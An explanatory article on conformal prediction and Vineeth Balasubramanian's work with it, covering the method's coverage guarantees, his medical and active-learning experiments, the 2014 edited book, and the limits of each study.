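# Vineeth N Balasubramanian's work on conformal prediction and the book "Conformal Prediction for Reliable Machine Learning"

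## What conformal prediction guarantees, and under which assumptions

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any predictive model's single answer into a set of possible answers. The set is built so that it misses the true answer no more often than a rate the user chooses beforehand. Vineeth N Balasubramanian, a computer scientist, wrote his doctoral thesis on the method at Arizona State University in 2010 and co-edited a book about it in 2014. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he joined the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad in July 2013, is still a professor there, and has also been a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India since October 2024.

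Most classifiers attach a score to each answer, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the score equals the probability that the answer is correct. A network may label a scan "benign" with a score of 0.97 without having a 97% chance of being right. Its parameters were fitted to the training examples, and a model usually fits those better than new ones, so a cut-off that looks safe on the training data lets through too many errors later. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) uses this overfitting problem to motivate conformal prediction, which avoids it by comparing a new example only with examples treated in exactly the same way.

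Conformal prediction was developed at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the late 1990s. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998, posted online in 2013), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik modified Vapnik's support-vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with as wide a gap as it can. Their version gave a measure of the evidence for each prediction. Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders published a second paper in 1999. The method is related to older statistical methods, including the rank tests and tolerance regions of the 1940s, and draws on Kolmogorov's definitions of randomness. "Transduction" was Vapnik's word for going straight from known examples to the one case at hand. Gammerman and Vovk explain in *Hedging predictions in machine learning* that induction first extracts a general rule and then applies it.

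### The algorithm, in full and split form

Conformal prediction starts from a nonconformity score, a number that measures how unusual an example is compared with the others. The score can come from any model. For regression, it may be the distance between the predicted and actual values; for classification, it may be the negative of the label's estimated probability. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, also use a nearest-neighbour score, which divides the distance to the closest example with the same label by the distance to the closest example with a different label.

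With n past examples, a new input and a chosen error rate ε, the full (or transductive) algorithm runs as follows.

1. Pick a candidate label and pretend it is correct. Add the new input with this label to the past examples, which makes n + 1.
2. Fit the model to all n + 1 and give every one of them a nonconformity score a_i, using a rule that ignores the order of the examples.
3. Compute the conformal p-value, p = #{i : a_i ≥ a_new} / (n + 1). This is the share of examples, the new one included, that are at least as strange as the new one.
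4. Keep the label if p > ε and drop it otherwise. Then go back to step 1 with the next label.

The labels that survive form the prediction set.

Suppose there are 19 past examples, two possible labels, A and B, and ε = 0.10. With label A on the new input, 6 of the 20 scores are at least as large as the new example's own, so p = 6/20 = 0.30. This is above ε, so the prediction set includes A. With label B, the new example has a higher score than all 19 past examples, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. This is below ε, so the prediction set is just {A}. No p-value here can fall below 1/20, so with ε = 0.04 and the same 19 examples, the prediction set would always contain both labels, whatever the model.

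The drawback of full conformal prediction is that the model must be refitted for every candidate answer to each new input. Ten possible labels require ten rounds of training, and a numerical answer has infinitely many candidates, although shortcuts exist for a few models such as ridge regression. For deep neural networks, the full version is computationally infeasible, as Nguyen, Barber and colleagues note in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*.

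Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and others introduced in 2002, avoids this by training the model only once. The user sets aside some examples as a calibration set, fits the model on the rest, and scores the calibration examples with the fitted model. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these n scores, where k is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up. A label stays in the prediction set if its score does not exceed the threshold. With 19 calibration examples and ε = 0.10, k is 18. This is equivalent to the p-value rule, since a new score at or below the 18th smallest has at least two calibration scores equal to or above it, which makes p at least 3/20. The calibration examples cannot also be used to train the model, and the prediction sets tend to be larger than the full method's.

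### Why ranks are enough

The guarantee assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with a bag of shuffled tiles, each with one value written on it. If the values are exchangeable, someone handed the bag has no reason to prefer one original order to another. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though each draw affects the next. Readings from a slowly drifting sensor are not exchangeable, nor are data from a hospital where the average patient age rises from year to year.

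In the run where the candidate label is the true one, all 20 examples are genuine and the scoring rule treats them alike, so the new example is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places when the scores are put in order. The algorithm drops the true label only if the new example is among the two strangest, which has a 2 in 20 chance. This proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, and it does not depend on what happens under the wrong labels. Tied scores can only raise the chance that the set includes the true label. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without ties, the coverage exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method does not greatly overshoot its target.

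Validity means that prediction sets miss the true label no more often than ε. Conformal prediction can achieve it without assuming a normal distribution and still give an interval almost as narrow as one from a method that does. Shafer and Vovk take 19 numbers that students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber produced in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn, and predict the twentieth at 95% confidence. R. A. Fisher's classical formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives an interval from 9.55 to 23.51. The conformal calculation assumes only exchangeability and gives 10 to about 23.8. Since the numbers are whole, both intervals amount to 10 to 23, which includes the actual twentieth number, 16.

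Vovk's 2002 paper "On-line confidence machines are well-calibrated", the first listed in *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*, covers long runs of predictions in the online setting, where the true label arrives after each prediction and joins the data before the next. If the data are exchangeable and the scores have no ties, the errors are independent of one another, even though each prediction reuses all the earlier examples. This is because each p-value depends on the order of the examples so far, while later p-values use those same examples without regard to their order. Over time, the share of prediction sets that miss the true label approaches ε.

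Many deployed models never receive the true label, or are calibrated once and keep the same threshold. Vovk's result does not carry over to them, because their errors all depend on one fixed calibration set. For independent draws and untied scores, the long-run coverage of a split predictor follows a known distribution around the target. At ε = 0.10, its standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration examples and just under one point with 999. A set of 19 examples satisfies the theorem, but a system calibrated on an unlucky draw may have only 80% coverage for as long as it runs.

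Exchangeability often fails in practice. If the distribution of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and labels has not, weighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee. Users can also test incoming data for signs that exchangeability has failed. A method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 drops the assumption altogether and instead raises the threshold after a miss and lowers it after a hit. With bounded scores and a suitable step size, the long-run error rate then approaches ε for any sequence of data. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues report that with a constant step size, even on well-behaved independent data, the chance of covering the next case keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and only the average over time is right.

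### What a poor model costs

Validity holds for any model, but a bad model makes the prediction sets less efficient, meaning larger and so less informative. If a model's scores are random noise, with ten possible labels and ε = 0.10, the prediction set includes the true label 90% of the time. It also includes each of the nine wrong labels 90% of the time, so the average set holds nine of the ten labels. When the answer is a number, a poor enough model can produce intervals of infinite width.

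Shafer and Vovk tested three scores on a classic dataset of iris flowers, using the length of one flower part to tell two species apart. They drew 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers and predicted the species of the last flower in each at 92% confidence.

| Score | Set contains the truth | One label, correct | Both labels | One label, wrong | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 959 | 164 | 795 | 32 | 9 |
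| Distance to species average | 918 | 441 | 477 | 33 | 49 |
| Simplified support-vector machine | 957 | 195 | 762 | 42 | 1 |

All three scores achieved roughly the guaranteed 92% coverage or more, and the two that overshot produced many ties. But the species average was much more useful, giving a single correct label more than twice as often as either of the other scores. The theorem doesn't specify which score to use, and much of the work in Balasubramanian's own experiments went into finding scores that shrink the prediction sets.

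In the table, when the nearest-neighbour score produced exactly one label, that label was right in 164 of 196 cases, or 84%. For the support-vector machine the figure was 82%. A user who took a single label to be 92% certain would have been too confident, because sets that contain both labels are always right and raise the average. Shafer and Vovk acknowledge that the 92% applies to the procedure before anyone sees the data. Once the set is known, the probability for that particular case may be different, and an empty set, for example, is certainly wrong.

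### Marginal and conditional coverage

The guarantee so far concerns marginal coverage, the rate at which sets contain the truth averaged over all cases. Conditional coverage is the same rate within a particular group or for a particular kind of input, and it can be far below the target even when marginal coverage meets it. Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 cases through a model at ε = 0.10. Of these, 900 are routine, and the sets contain the truth in 855 of them, or 95%. The other 100 come from patients with a rare condition, and the sets contain the truth in only 45 of them. Marginal coverage is 900 out of 1,000, exactly the guaranteed 90%, even though the sets miss the truth in most of the rare-condition cases.

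Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that when inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every possible input for every distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short argument. For any input x and any absurd answer y, there is a second distribution that matches the real one except that it very rarely produces exactly the pair (x, y). Under that distribution, y is the right answer at x, so the method has to include it there at least 90% of the time. But a finite dataset from the second distribution will almost always look just like one from the real distribution, so the method must include y at x under the real one too. Since y was arbitrary, the method has to include every answer at least 90% of the time, and for numerical predictions the expected width of the interval is infinite. A method with this guarantee for all distributions is therefore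 useless even on smooth, easy ones.

Weakening the requirement slightly helps little. Suppose we require 90% coverage within every subset that holds at least a tenth of the cases, without naming the subsets. Running the ordinary method at 99% coverage achieves this, because it allows about 10 misses per 1,000 patients, and even if all 10 fell within the same group of 100, the sets would still be right for the other 90. A further theorem implies that, in general, no method can do much better than raising the overall coverage level in this way.

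Mondrian conformal prediction defines the groups in advance and calibrates each one separately. The clinic would compare a rare-condition patient only with earlier rare-condition patients, and the 90% guarantee would then hold within that group and within the routine one. The groups can also be the labels themselves, so that the sets include the correct label for 90% of the malignant scans and 90% of the benign ones. The algorithm then compares each candidate label only with past examples of that label.

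The guarantee within each group is as strong as the original one, but it relies on that group's own examples. With fewer than nine examples in a group, the method can't rule anything out at ε = 0.10, so a label that rare appears in every prediction set. Newer work extends the method to overlapping groups. Someone still has to choose the groups and record which ones each case belongs to. If the clinic never recorded who had the rare condition, it can't calibrate separately for those patients.

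## His experiments from 2008 to 2015

Balasubramanian's thesis, *Conformal Predictions in Multimedia Pattern Recognition* (2010), starts from the observation that people can often tell whether they are certain of a decision. He argued that machine-learning systems were not yet ready to do this. Existing measures of confidence, such as those from Bayesian statistics, required strong assumptions or gave impractical or unreliable results. Conformal prediction appealed to him because its confidence levels match the actual error rates in the online setting and because it works with any classifier or regression method.

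The thesis makes three contributions: a way to learn a distance measure that shrinks the prediction sets, a comparison of ways to combine p-values from several models, and a rule for choosing which new examples a person should label. Balasubramanian tested them on four problems where mistakes can be serious. Two were classification problems, predicting heart patients' risk of complications and recognising people from several kinds of signal. The other two were regression, estimating the angle of a person's head and predicting saliency (which regions stand out) in radiological images. His laboratory at Arizona State built healthcare and assistive technology, including a prototype that helps blind people in social situations. Vovk was on the thesis committee.

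### Complications after a coronary stent

In *Support Vector Machine Based Conformal Predictors for Risk of Complications* (2009), Balasubramanian, Gouripeddi and colleagues tried to predict which patients would have complications after receiving a drug-eluting stent, a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open and slowly releases a drug. Some patients later develop a clot in the stent or a renewed narrowing of the artery, which can cause chest pain, a heart attack or death. The researchers suggested that physicians could use the confidence measures when deciding how to manage each patient.

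Balasubramanian and colleagues selected 2,312 patients from the registry of Advanced Cardiac Specialists, a practice in Phoenix, Arizona. The patients had received a stent between 2003 and 2007 and came back for follow-up during the next 12 months. The researchers trained a support-vector machine on a random 75% of the patients, using their history, symptoms, artery images and details of the procedure. It was right 94% of the time on the other 25%. The conformal version's error rate never exceeded 5% at the 95% confidence level, or 10% at the 90% level.

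The 94% is hard to interpret because complications were the rarer outcome. If 6% of patients had complications, a model that predicted "no complications" for everybody would also be right 94% of the time. Gouripeddi, Panchanathan and colleagues described this imbalance as a significant challenge in a companion study, *Predicting risk of complications following a drug eluting stent procedure* (2009). They dealt with it using SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. Their model also had 94% accuracy, but its area under the ROC curve, 0.97, is more informative. It means that, given one patient with complications and one without, the model gives the first a higher risk score 97% of the time. But SMOTE can inflate such results if researchers apply it before splitting the data into training and test sets, because some of the artificial training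 patients are then blends of test patients.

In *Ranking Predictors of Complications following a Drug Eluting Stent Procedure*, Gouripeddi, Balasubramanian and colleagues started with 145 features for the same 2,312 patients and repeatedly dropped the least useful one. All the support-vector machines they tried did better with the top 75 features than with all 145. The researchers warned that having so many features and comparatively few patients created a high risk of overfitting.

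The conformal error rates show that the method was implemented properly, but not that the same rates would hold at another hospital or for patients treated a few years later with newer stents. A random split of one registry makes the training and test patients exchangeable, so the theorem already implies error rates of about 5% and 10% or less.

Testing a model on patients treated after those it was trained on is harder. *Predicting complications of percutaneous coronary intervention using a novel support vector method* reports models trained on 41,016 cases from a Michigan registry for 2007 and 2008, then tested on 20,289 cases from 2009. The registry covered many hospitals, but the study predicted complications during the procedure, not over the following year.

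The errors may also fall mainly on patients who have complications. Suppose that 5% of the 578 test patients in the Phoenix study, or 29 people, had complications. A predictor at 95% confidence could wrongly predict no complications for all 29 and still meet its guarantee. Mondrian conformal prediction would prevent this by calibrating separately for each outcome, but it would need data from enough past patients with complications.

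The study was also retrospective. The researchers already knew the outcomes, and no physician used the predictions to treat these patients, so the study can't show whether the confidence measures would change treatment or improve patients' outcomes. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar patients treated with and without the predictions. The sample also leaves out patients who didn't return for follow-up, and their outcomes may have been different.

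### Learning a distance that shrinks the sets

A prediction set that contains both "complications" and "no complications" is never wrong, but it doesn't help a physician. Balasubramanian, Chakraborty, Panchanathan and Ye (2010) worked on making such sets rarer in *Kernel learning for efficiency maximization in the conformal predictions framework* and tested their method on three datasets. A workshop version by Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and Panchanathan, *Multiple Kernel Learning for Efficient Conformal Predictions*, gives the results for the stent patients.

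They used a nearest-neighbour score like Shafer and Vovk's, but summed the distances to the k closest examples of each class instead of using only the closest one. This score best separates the correct label from the wrong one when examples of the same class lie close together and the two classes lie far apart, so the researchers looked for a transformation of the data that achieves both.

An ordinary support-vector machine already takes care of the gap between classes. It finds the boundary, defined by a weight vector w and an offset b, that minimises ½wᵀw while keeping every training example on the correct side: yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) ≥ 1. Balasubramanian and his co-authors added a penalty for spread within each class, and minimised

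½wᵀ(I + λS)w

under the same conditions. Here S is a matrix that measures how much examples of the same class differ from one another in each direction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If we write Λ for I + λS, the problem turns out to be the same as training an ordinary support-vector machine on the transformed data Λ^(−1/2)x. The transformation shrinks the directions in which patients with the same outcome vary a lot, so those directions count for less when measuring distance. The algorithm then mixes several kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two examples, and learns how much weight to give each one.

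The table shows how many of the 578 test patients received both labels.

| Method | 80% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 0 | 1 | 181 | 522 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 15 | 0 | 0 | 193 | 500 |
| Single Gaussian kernel | 0 | 1 | 184 | 512 |
| Single polynomial kernel | 0 | 2 | 176 | 517 |
| Learned mix of polynomial kernels | 0 | 0 | 141 | 461 |
| Learned mix of Gaussian kernels | 0 | 0 | 137 | 470 |

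At 95% confidence, the best learned mix gave both labels to 137 patients, 22% fewer than the best standard method. At 99%, even the best method gave both labels to 80% of patients, which left only 117 with a more definite answer. A 1% error rate over 578 patients is about six errors, all of which would fall among those 117, so their error rate could be around 5%.

The zeros at 80% confidence are less impressive than they seem. At that level, roughly 116 of the 578 sets should miss the true label, either because they contain the wrong label or because they are empty. The table counts neither kind of miss. The researchers also tried many settings for each method and chose the best. If they used the test patients to choose, all the counts are somewhat too favourable. They repeated the experiment five times but didn't report how much the results varied.

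Balasubramanian and colleagues assumed validity because they held that conformal prediction always guarantees it, but the guarantee requires the scoring rule to treat the new patient exactly like the old ones. If the algorithm learns its kernel once from the training patients' labels, those patients will tend to look less strange than new ones, and the prediction sets will miss the true label too often. To avoid this, the algorithm has to relearn the kernel for each new patient and candidate label, as in full conformal prediction, or learn it from separate data, as in split conformal prediction.

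Pekala, Llorens and Wang (2012) worked on the same problem in *Local distance metric learning for efficient conformal predictors*. They derived a different criterion for learning distances, intended to produce as many single-label prediction sets as possible.

In 2015, Jaiswal and Balasubramanian used efficiency to choose between models. All conformal predictors have the same coverage guarantee, so it makes sense to prefer the one with the smallest prediction sets. But if you compare 50 models on one calibration set and keep the one with the smallest sets, its sets may be small partly because that calibration set happened to make its threshold too low. Choosing the model on one set of examples and calibrating it on another avoids this. Balasubramanian also helped produce PyCP, a software toolkit for conformal prediction, in 2013.

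### Combining evidence from several sources

In the earliest of these experiments, Balasubramanian, Panchanathan and Chakraborty classified the direction in which people's heads were turned in photographs from FERET, a standard database of faces (*Multiple Cue Integration in Transductive Confidence Machines for Head Pose Classification*, 2008). They extracted several kinds of visual cue from each image and combined the results into a single p-value for each candidate direction. They concluded that confidence measures could make online learning considerably more accurate.

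The thesis compared several statistical methods for combining p-values and found quantile methods useful for keeping the confidence levels calibrated. Balasubramanian and his co-authors extended this in work published online in 2013 and in print in 2015. They treated each source of data as an independent test of the candidate label, and tried the methods on recognising people from several kinds of signal and on estimating head pose from several image features. Quantile methods again gave the best calibration.

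The best-known alternative is Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values. *Batch Mode Active Learning for Multimedia Pattern Recognition* (Chakraborty, 2013), a thesis from the same laboratory, gives the combined p-value as k(1 − ln k), where k is the product of two p-values. If both p-values are 0.04, then k is 0.0016 and the combined p-value is about 0.012. This is correct if the two sources are independent, because two small p-values are then less likely to occur together than one is to occur alone.

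Now suppose that the second source just repeats the first. It adds no evidence, so the combined p-value should still be 0.04, but Fisher's method gives 0.012. With an error rate of 0.02, it would drop the label without enough evidence. If the two p-values are always identical and the chosen error rate is 5%, Fisher's method drops the true label about 9% of the time.

A quantile method converts each p-value into a position on the normal bell curve, adds the positions, divides by the square root of the number of sources and converts the result back into a p-value. It gives equal weight to evidence for and against a label. If one source gives 0.04 and the other 0.96, they cancel out to a combined p-value of 0.5. Fisher's method gives 0.16, because the small p-value dominates the product. This may partly explain why quantile methods did better in the experiments.

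But the standard quantile formula also assumes independence, and it does even worse than Fisher's method when one source repeats another. In that case, it combines two p-values of 0.04 into 0.007, and at a chosen error rate of 5% it drops the true label about 12% of the time. The good calibration that Balasubramanian found therefore may not carry over to other data. Features of the same photograph are especially likely to be dependent, since bad lighting or a hat could affect all of them. A face and a voice are probably less dependent, although a poor recording can affect both.

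A safer option is to double the smaller of two p-values. This is valid however the sources are related, because the chance that at least one p-value falls to ε/2 or below is never more than ε. In the example this gives 0.08, and the drawback is weaker evidence when the sources really are independent. Vovk and his co-authors returned to the problem in 2020 and 2022, in papers on averaging p-values and on merging them under arbitrary dependence. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) cites both. Another option is to combine the models' raw outputs into one nonconformity score and compute a single p-value. The original guarantee then applies, even if the sources overlap completely.

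### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning reduces the time people spend labelling data by requesting only the labels that would improve the model most. In the online version, examples arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must immediately decide whether to request each label.

Ho, who later co-edited the book with Balasubramanian and Vovk, developed an active learning method called Query by Transduction with Harry Wechsler. It computes a conformal p-value for each possible label of an example, and selects the example for labelling when the two highest p-values are close. According to Ho's project page, *Sequential Active Learning by Transductive Inference*, the method compared favourably with random selection and several established methods.

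Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and Panchanathan (2009), in *Generalized Query by Transduction for Online Active Learning*, extended the method to use the p-values of all the labels. They put the differences between them into a matrix,

Cᵢⱼ = |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|,

where Pᵢ is the p-value of label i, and took the matrix's largest eigenvalue, η. This is zero when all the p-values are equal and grows as they move apart. With two labels, η is simply the difference between the two p-values, so the rule is the same as Ho and Wechsler's. The algorithm asks for a label when η is small. In practice, it computes the largest eigenvalue of the inverse matrix, which equals 1/η, and asks when this exceeds a threshold.

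The threshold starts at the value that corresponds to differences of 0.01 between the p-values. If the algorithm processes a certain number of examples without requesting a label, it halves the threshold, so that differences of 0.02 are small enough, and later cuts it to a third and then a quarter of the original. The inverse doesn't exist when two p-values are equal, which can easily happen because conformal p-values are all multiples of 1/(n + 1). Using η directly avoids this problem.

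With three or more labels, the rule can fail to distinguish a near tie between the top two from a clear lead. Suppose the p-values are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.02. The first two labels are almost tied, so knowing the true one would be useful. If the p-values are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.02, the first label is clearly ahead. Yet η is about 0.39 in both cases, because it depends on all the differences between p-values, and the low third p-value makes two of them large in the first case. Ho and Wechsler's rule uses only the top two p-values, which differ by 0.02 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. The generalised method does let the user include only some of the p-values, and using the top two would restore the original rule.

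Chakraborty describes experiments on five standard datasets, each with two to seven classes. The comparison methods were random selection, Query by Transduction, labelling examples near a support-vector machine's boundary, and labelling examples on which two classifiers disagree. The researchers averaged the results over three random splits of each dataset and ten orderings of the examples in each split.

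On the Musk dataset, the generalised method reached its peak accuracy after about 80 labels, while Query by Transduction needed about 160. Musk has only two classes, so the eigenvalue can't explain the improvement, which Chakraborty attributes to the changing threshold. The number of labels fell to about 50 when the researchers used Fisher's method to combine p-values from a support-vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, even though both classifiers had learned from the same data. The risk is smaller here than in the stent study, because a misleading p-value can lead to a wasted label or a missed useful one, but not to false confidence in a diagnosis.

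Across the five datasets, the generalised method reached its peak accuracy with a smaller share of the available labels than the other methods. This measure can underrate a method that learns quickly and then keeps making tiny improvements. Chakraborty notes that on two of the datasets the other methods improved at a reasonable rate but peaked only after using almost all the labels. The generalised method also did well at recognising faces in VidTIMIT, a collection of videos. Its main drawback is that, like full conformal prediction, it requires a lot of computation. The researchers reduced this by using support-vector machines that can learn from one more example without starting again.

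Active learning also undermines the conformal guarantee, because the algorithm deliberately picks uncertain examples to label. The labelled data gradually stop resembling the incoming data, and the two are no longer exchangeable. A system that also needs reliable prediction sets would have to label some examples at random and keep them for calibration. In *Active Learning*, a chapter of the 2014 book, Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and colleagues extended the approach to several classifiers and sources of information.

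## The 2014 book and what its methods offer a system in use

Balasubramanian, Ho and Vovk edited *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Machine Learning* (2014), which has thirteen chapters. Vovk wrote chapters 1 and 2, which cover the theory. Chapters 3 to 9 adapt the method to other tasks, and chapters 10 to 13 describe applications. Balasubramanian and four co-authors wrote the chapter on active learning, and other researchers wrote most of the rest.

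*Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, a 2005 monograph by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, developed the mathematics of online prediction, including tests of exchangeability. The 2014 book condenses the theory and adds newer results, such as how much a split predictor's coverage can vary from one calibration set to another. Most of the book covers applications, such as choosing a model's input features, detecting anomalies and recognising faces.

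*Computing Reviews* "highly recommended" the book to readers who want machine-learning techniques with formal guarantees. The publisher also quotes Zentralblatt MATH and HPCMagazine, but both quotes closely follow the book's own description, so they are weak evidence of the reviewers' opinions. Scopus, a citation database, counted only two citations of the medical chapter, although researchers often cite a collection as a whole.

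Balasubramanian also taught the method to other researchers. He gave tutorials with Ho, Panchanathan and Vovk at two American conferences in 2011, and he lists another with Ho and Vovk in Nancy in September 2014, five months after the book came out. In December 2015 he ran a four-day Indo-UK workshop at IIT Hyderabad with British and Indian government funding. The programme included talks on ship tracking and malicious network traffic, a drug discovery talk by AstraZeneca researchers, and short presentations from six other companies.

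In the workshop's last talk, *Open Problems/Emerging Directions in Conformal Prediction* (2015), Vovk said medicine was very well suited to conformal prediction because individual predictions matter there. He said the method still needed good software packages and ways to handle very large datasets. Balasubramanian's kernel study had measured efficiency by the percentage of uncertain predictions. Vovk criticised this measure because it encourages strange scores, and he preferred the average size of the prediction sets.

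### When a set holds several labels or none

A deployed classifier needs some way to abstain. In his workshop lecture, *Introduction to Conformal Prediction* (2015), Balasubramanian gave the example of a patient whose prediction set is {high risk} at 80% confidence and {high risk, low risk} at 95%. A hospital that requires 95% confidence could refer this patient to a physician. In the book's medical chapter, *Biomedical Applications* (2014), Nouretdinov, Bellotti and Gammerman similarly suggest further tests when a set contains several diagnoses.

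*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a breast cancer patient whose prediction set contained three labels that disagreed about HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The natural next step was a laboratory test for HER2. Across four classification tasks, the prediction set included the correct label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's single best answer was wrong. This figure is hard to interpret without the size of the sets, since a set that always lists every label would score 100%. In the other 20.3% of these cases, the set left out the correct label, and if it contained only one label, the physician would have had no warning.

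An empty set means that every label has a p-value at or below the error rate. Balasubramanian's lecture gives two numbers that help to interpret an empty set. Confidence is one minus the second-highest p-value, and credibility is the highest p-value. If the p-values are 0.03 for "high risk" and 0.01 for "low risk", confidence in "high risk" is 0.99, but credibility is only 0.03. The patient looks unusual under both labels, so reporting only the confidence would be misleading. Low credibility can mean that the training data are biased or that the patient is unlike the people in them.

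However, an empty set isn't a reliable test for unfamiliar inputs. Some ordinary inputs produce one by chance, and a neural network may give a high score to an image of something absent from its training data.

### Anomalies, faces and network traffic

Conformal anomaly detection applies the same idea without labels. The algorithm scores how unusual a new example is, computes its p-value against a set of normal examples, and raises an alarm if the p-value is at or below ε. If the new example is normal and exchangeable with the others, the chance of a false alarm is at most ε. Rikard Laxhammar of the Swedish company Saab wrote the book's chapter *Anomaly Detection*, which includes methods for the paths of moving objects. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) still make the same argument for the method, that with an ad hoc threshold nobody can say how often the system will flag normal cases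 by mistake.

With this control, most alarms can still be false. If 10,000 normal ships and 10 smugglers pass a port and ε = 0.01, the system will flag about 100 normal ships. Even if it catches all 10 smugglers, only 10 of about 110 alarms, or 9%, are real. The number of smugglers the system catches depends on the score, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The biometrics chapter covers open-set face recognition, where the person in front of the camera may not be in the database. The system can compute a p-value for each person in the database and answer "unknown" if all the p-values are low. The usual guarantee limits how often the system drops the correct name for someone in the database, but not how often it matches a stranger to somebody, because a stranger has no correct name among the candidates. At a building's entrance, matching a stranger is probably the more serious error.

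Network operators want to identify types of traffic and predict how much capacity they will need. Dashevskiy and Luo address both problems in *Network Traffic Classification and Demand Prediction*. In earlier experiments on public datasets of real traffic, they found that conformal prediction gave reliable classifications in the online setting. That setting requires the true label after every prediction, which an operator may not have. Predicting demand is harder still because traffic in one minute depends on traffic in the previous minute, so the raw measurements are not exchangeable.

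### Detecting change with a martingale

Exchangeability can also fail after a system has worked well for months. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* notes that this can happen in a hospital when the system encounters a rare kind of tissue, a different manufacturer's scanner or a new patient population. The book's chapter on change detection uses p-values to test for such changes as the data arrive.

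If the data are exchangeable and the algorithm breaks ties at random, the successive p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the p-values will be small. After each example, the gambler's money is multiplied by κp^(κ−1), where p is the new p-value and κ is a number between 0 and 1. After n examples the gambler has

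Mₙ = κp₁^(κ−1) × κp₂^(κ−1) × … × κpₙ^(κ−1).

The average of κp^(κ−1) over p from 0 to 1 is 1, so the bet is fair. A running total from fair bets is a martingale. With κ = 0.5, each factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

The system raises an alarm if the money reaches 20. While the data remain exchangeable, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however long the system runs. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The bets are fair and the money can't go below zero, so the gambler's average final amount is at most the original 1. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, the average would be more than 1.

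*Detecting Changes in Data Streams by Testing Exchangeability* summarises Ho and Wechsler's experiments with this approach. The algorithm passes through the data only once and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A support-vector machine that used it to adapt to changes compared favourably with one that learned from a sliding window of recent examples. Ho and Wechsler also used several martingales together to find cuts between shots in videos. Balasubramanian's lecture presents a randomised version as a test of exchangeability for the four problems in his thesis. Such a test can provide evidence against exchangeability, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the data are exchangeable.

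The 5% bound doesn't guarantee that the alarm will sound quickly after a real change. On ordinary data, the gambler with κ = 0.5 typically loses about 18% per example and has around 4 billionths of a unit left after 100 examples. An alarm then takes 14 p-values of 0.01 in a row, when two would have been enough at the start. In *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales*, Eliades and Papadopoulos designed a different bet to deal with this problem. Another remedy is to restart at 1 whenever the money falls below 1, which gives up the lifetime bound of 5% but still limits how often false alarms occur.

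Changed data also start to look normal as they accumulate. Suppose 100 ordinary examples are followed by 25 from a new scanner, all stranger than the first 100. The next scan from that scanner will typically rank near the middle of the 25, so its p-value will be about 0.1. Some newer methods avoid this by comparing every example with a fixed reference set. But *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that one such method's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 ordinary examples. The method is designed to match the best single bet over the whole history, which is a poor target when most of that history predates the change.

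The operator can't tell from an alarm what to do, either. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use martingales to decide when to retrain a model, but a change in the inputs may leave the model just as accurate. *WATCH* (2025) introduces weighted martingales that can adapt to mild changes in the inputs while still monitoring for more harmful changes.

### When true labels arrive late or never

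Balasubramanian's lecture includes a theorem about what he called a "lazy, slow teacher", who reveals only some labels, and does so late. Suppose the labels arrive after predictions n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on. If the data are exchangeable, the error rate approaches ε in probability if and only if the ratio nₖ/nₖ₋₁ approaches 1.

Few labels are needed to meet this condition. If they arrive after predictions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the ratio approaches 1, and a million predictions need only 1,000 labels. The condition fails if they arrive after predictions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the ratio stays at 2.

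The theorem describes long-run behavior and assumes that the schedule for revealing labels doesn't depend on the labels themselves. In a hospital it often does, because patients with chest pain are more likely to come back, so the hospital may learn about complications more often than about good outcomes. Delay also makes change harder to detect. If a model predicts complications within 12 months, outcomes are incomplete for every patient treated in the past year, and physicians may be using a different stent by the time the data are complete.

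If no labels arrive, a split predictor keeps its guarantee as long as new cases remain exchangeable with the calibration set, but nobody can measure its error rate. Monitoring the inputs helps only partly. If a new drug halves the risk of complications for the same kinds of patient, the predictions will be wrong even though the inputs look the same as before.

### How people decide with prediction sets

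Referring difficult cases to a person helps only if that person can make good use of the prediction set. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers on clinical uses of the method, and most of the research was done without input from practising clinicians.

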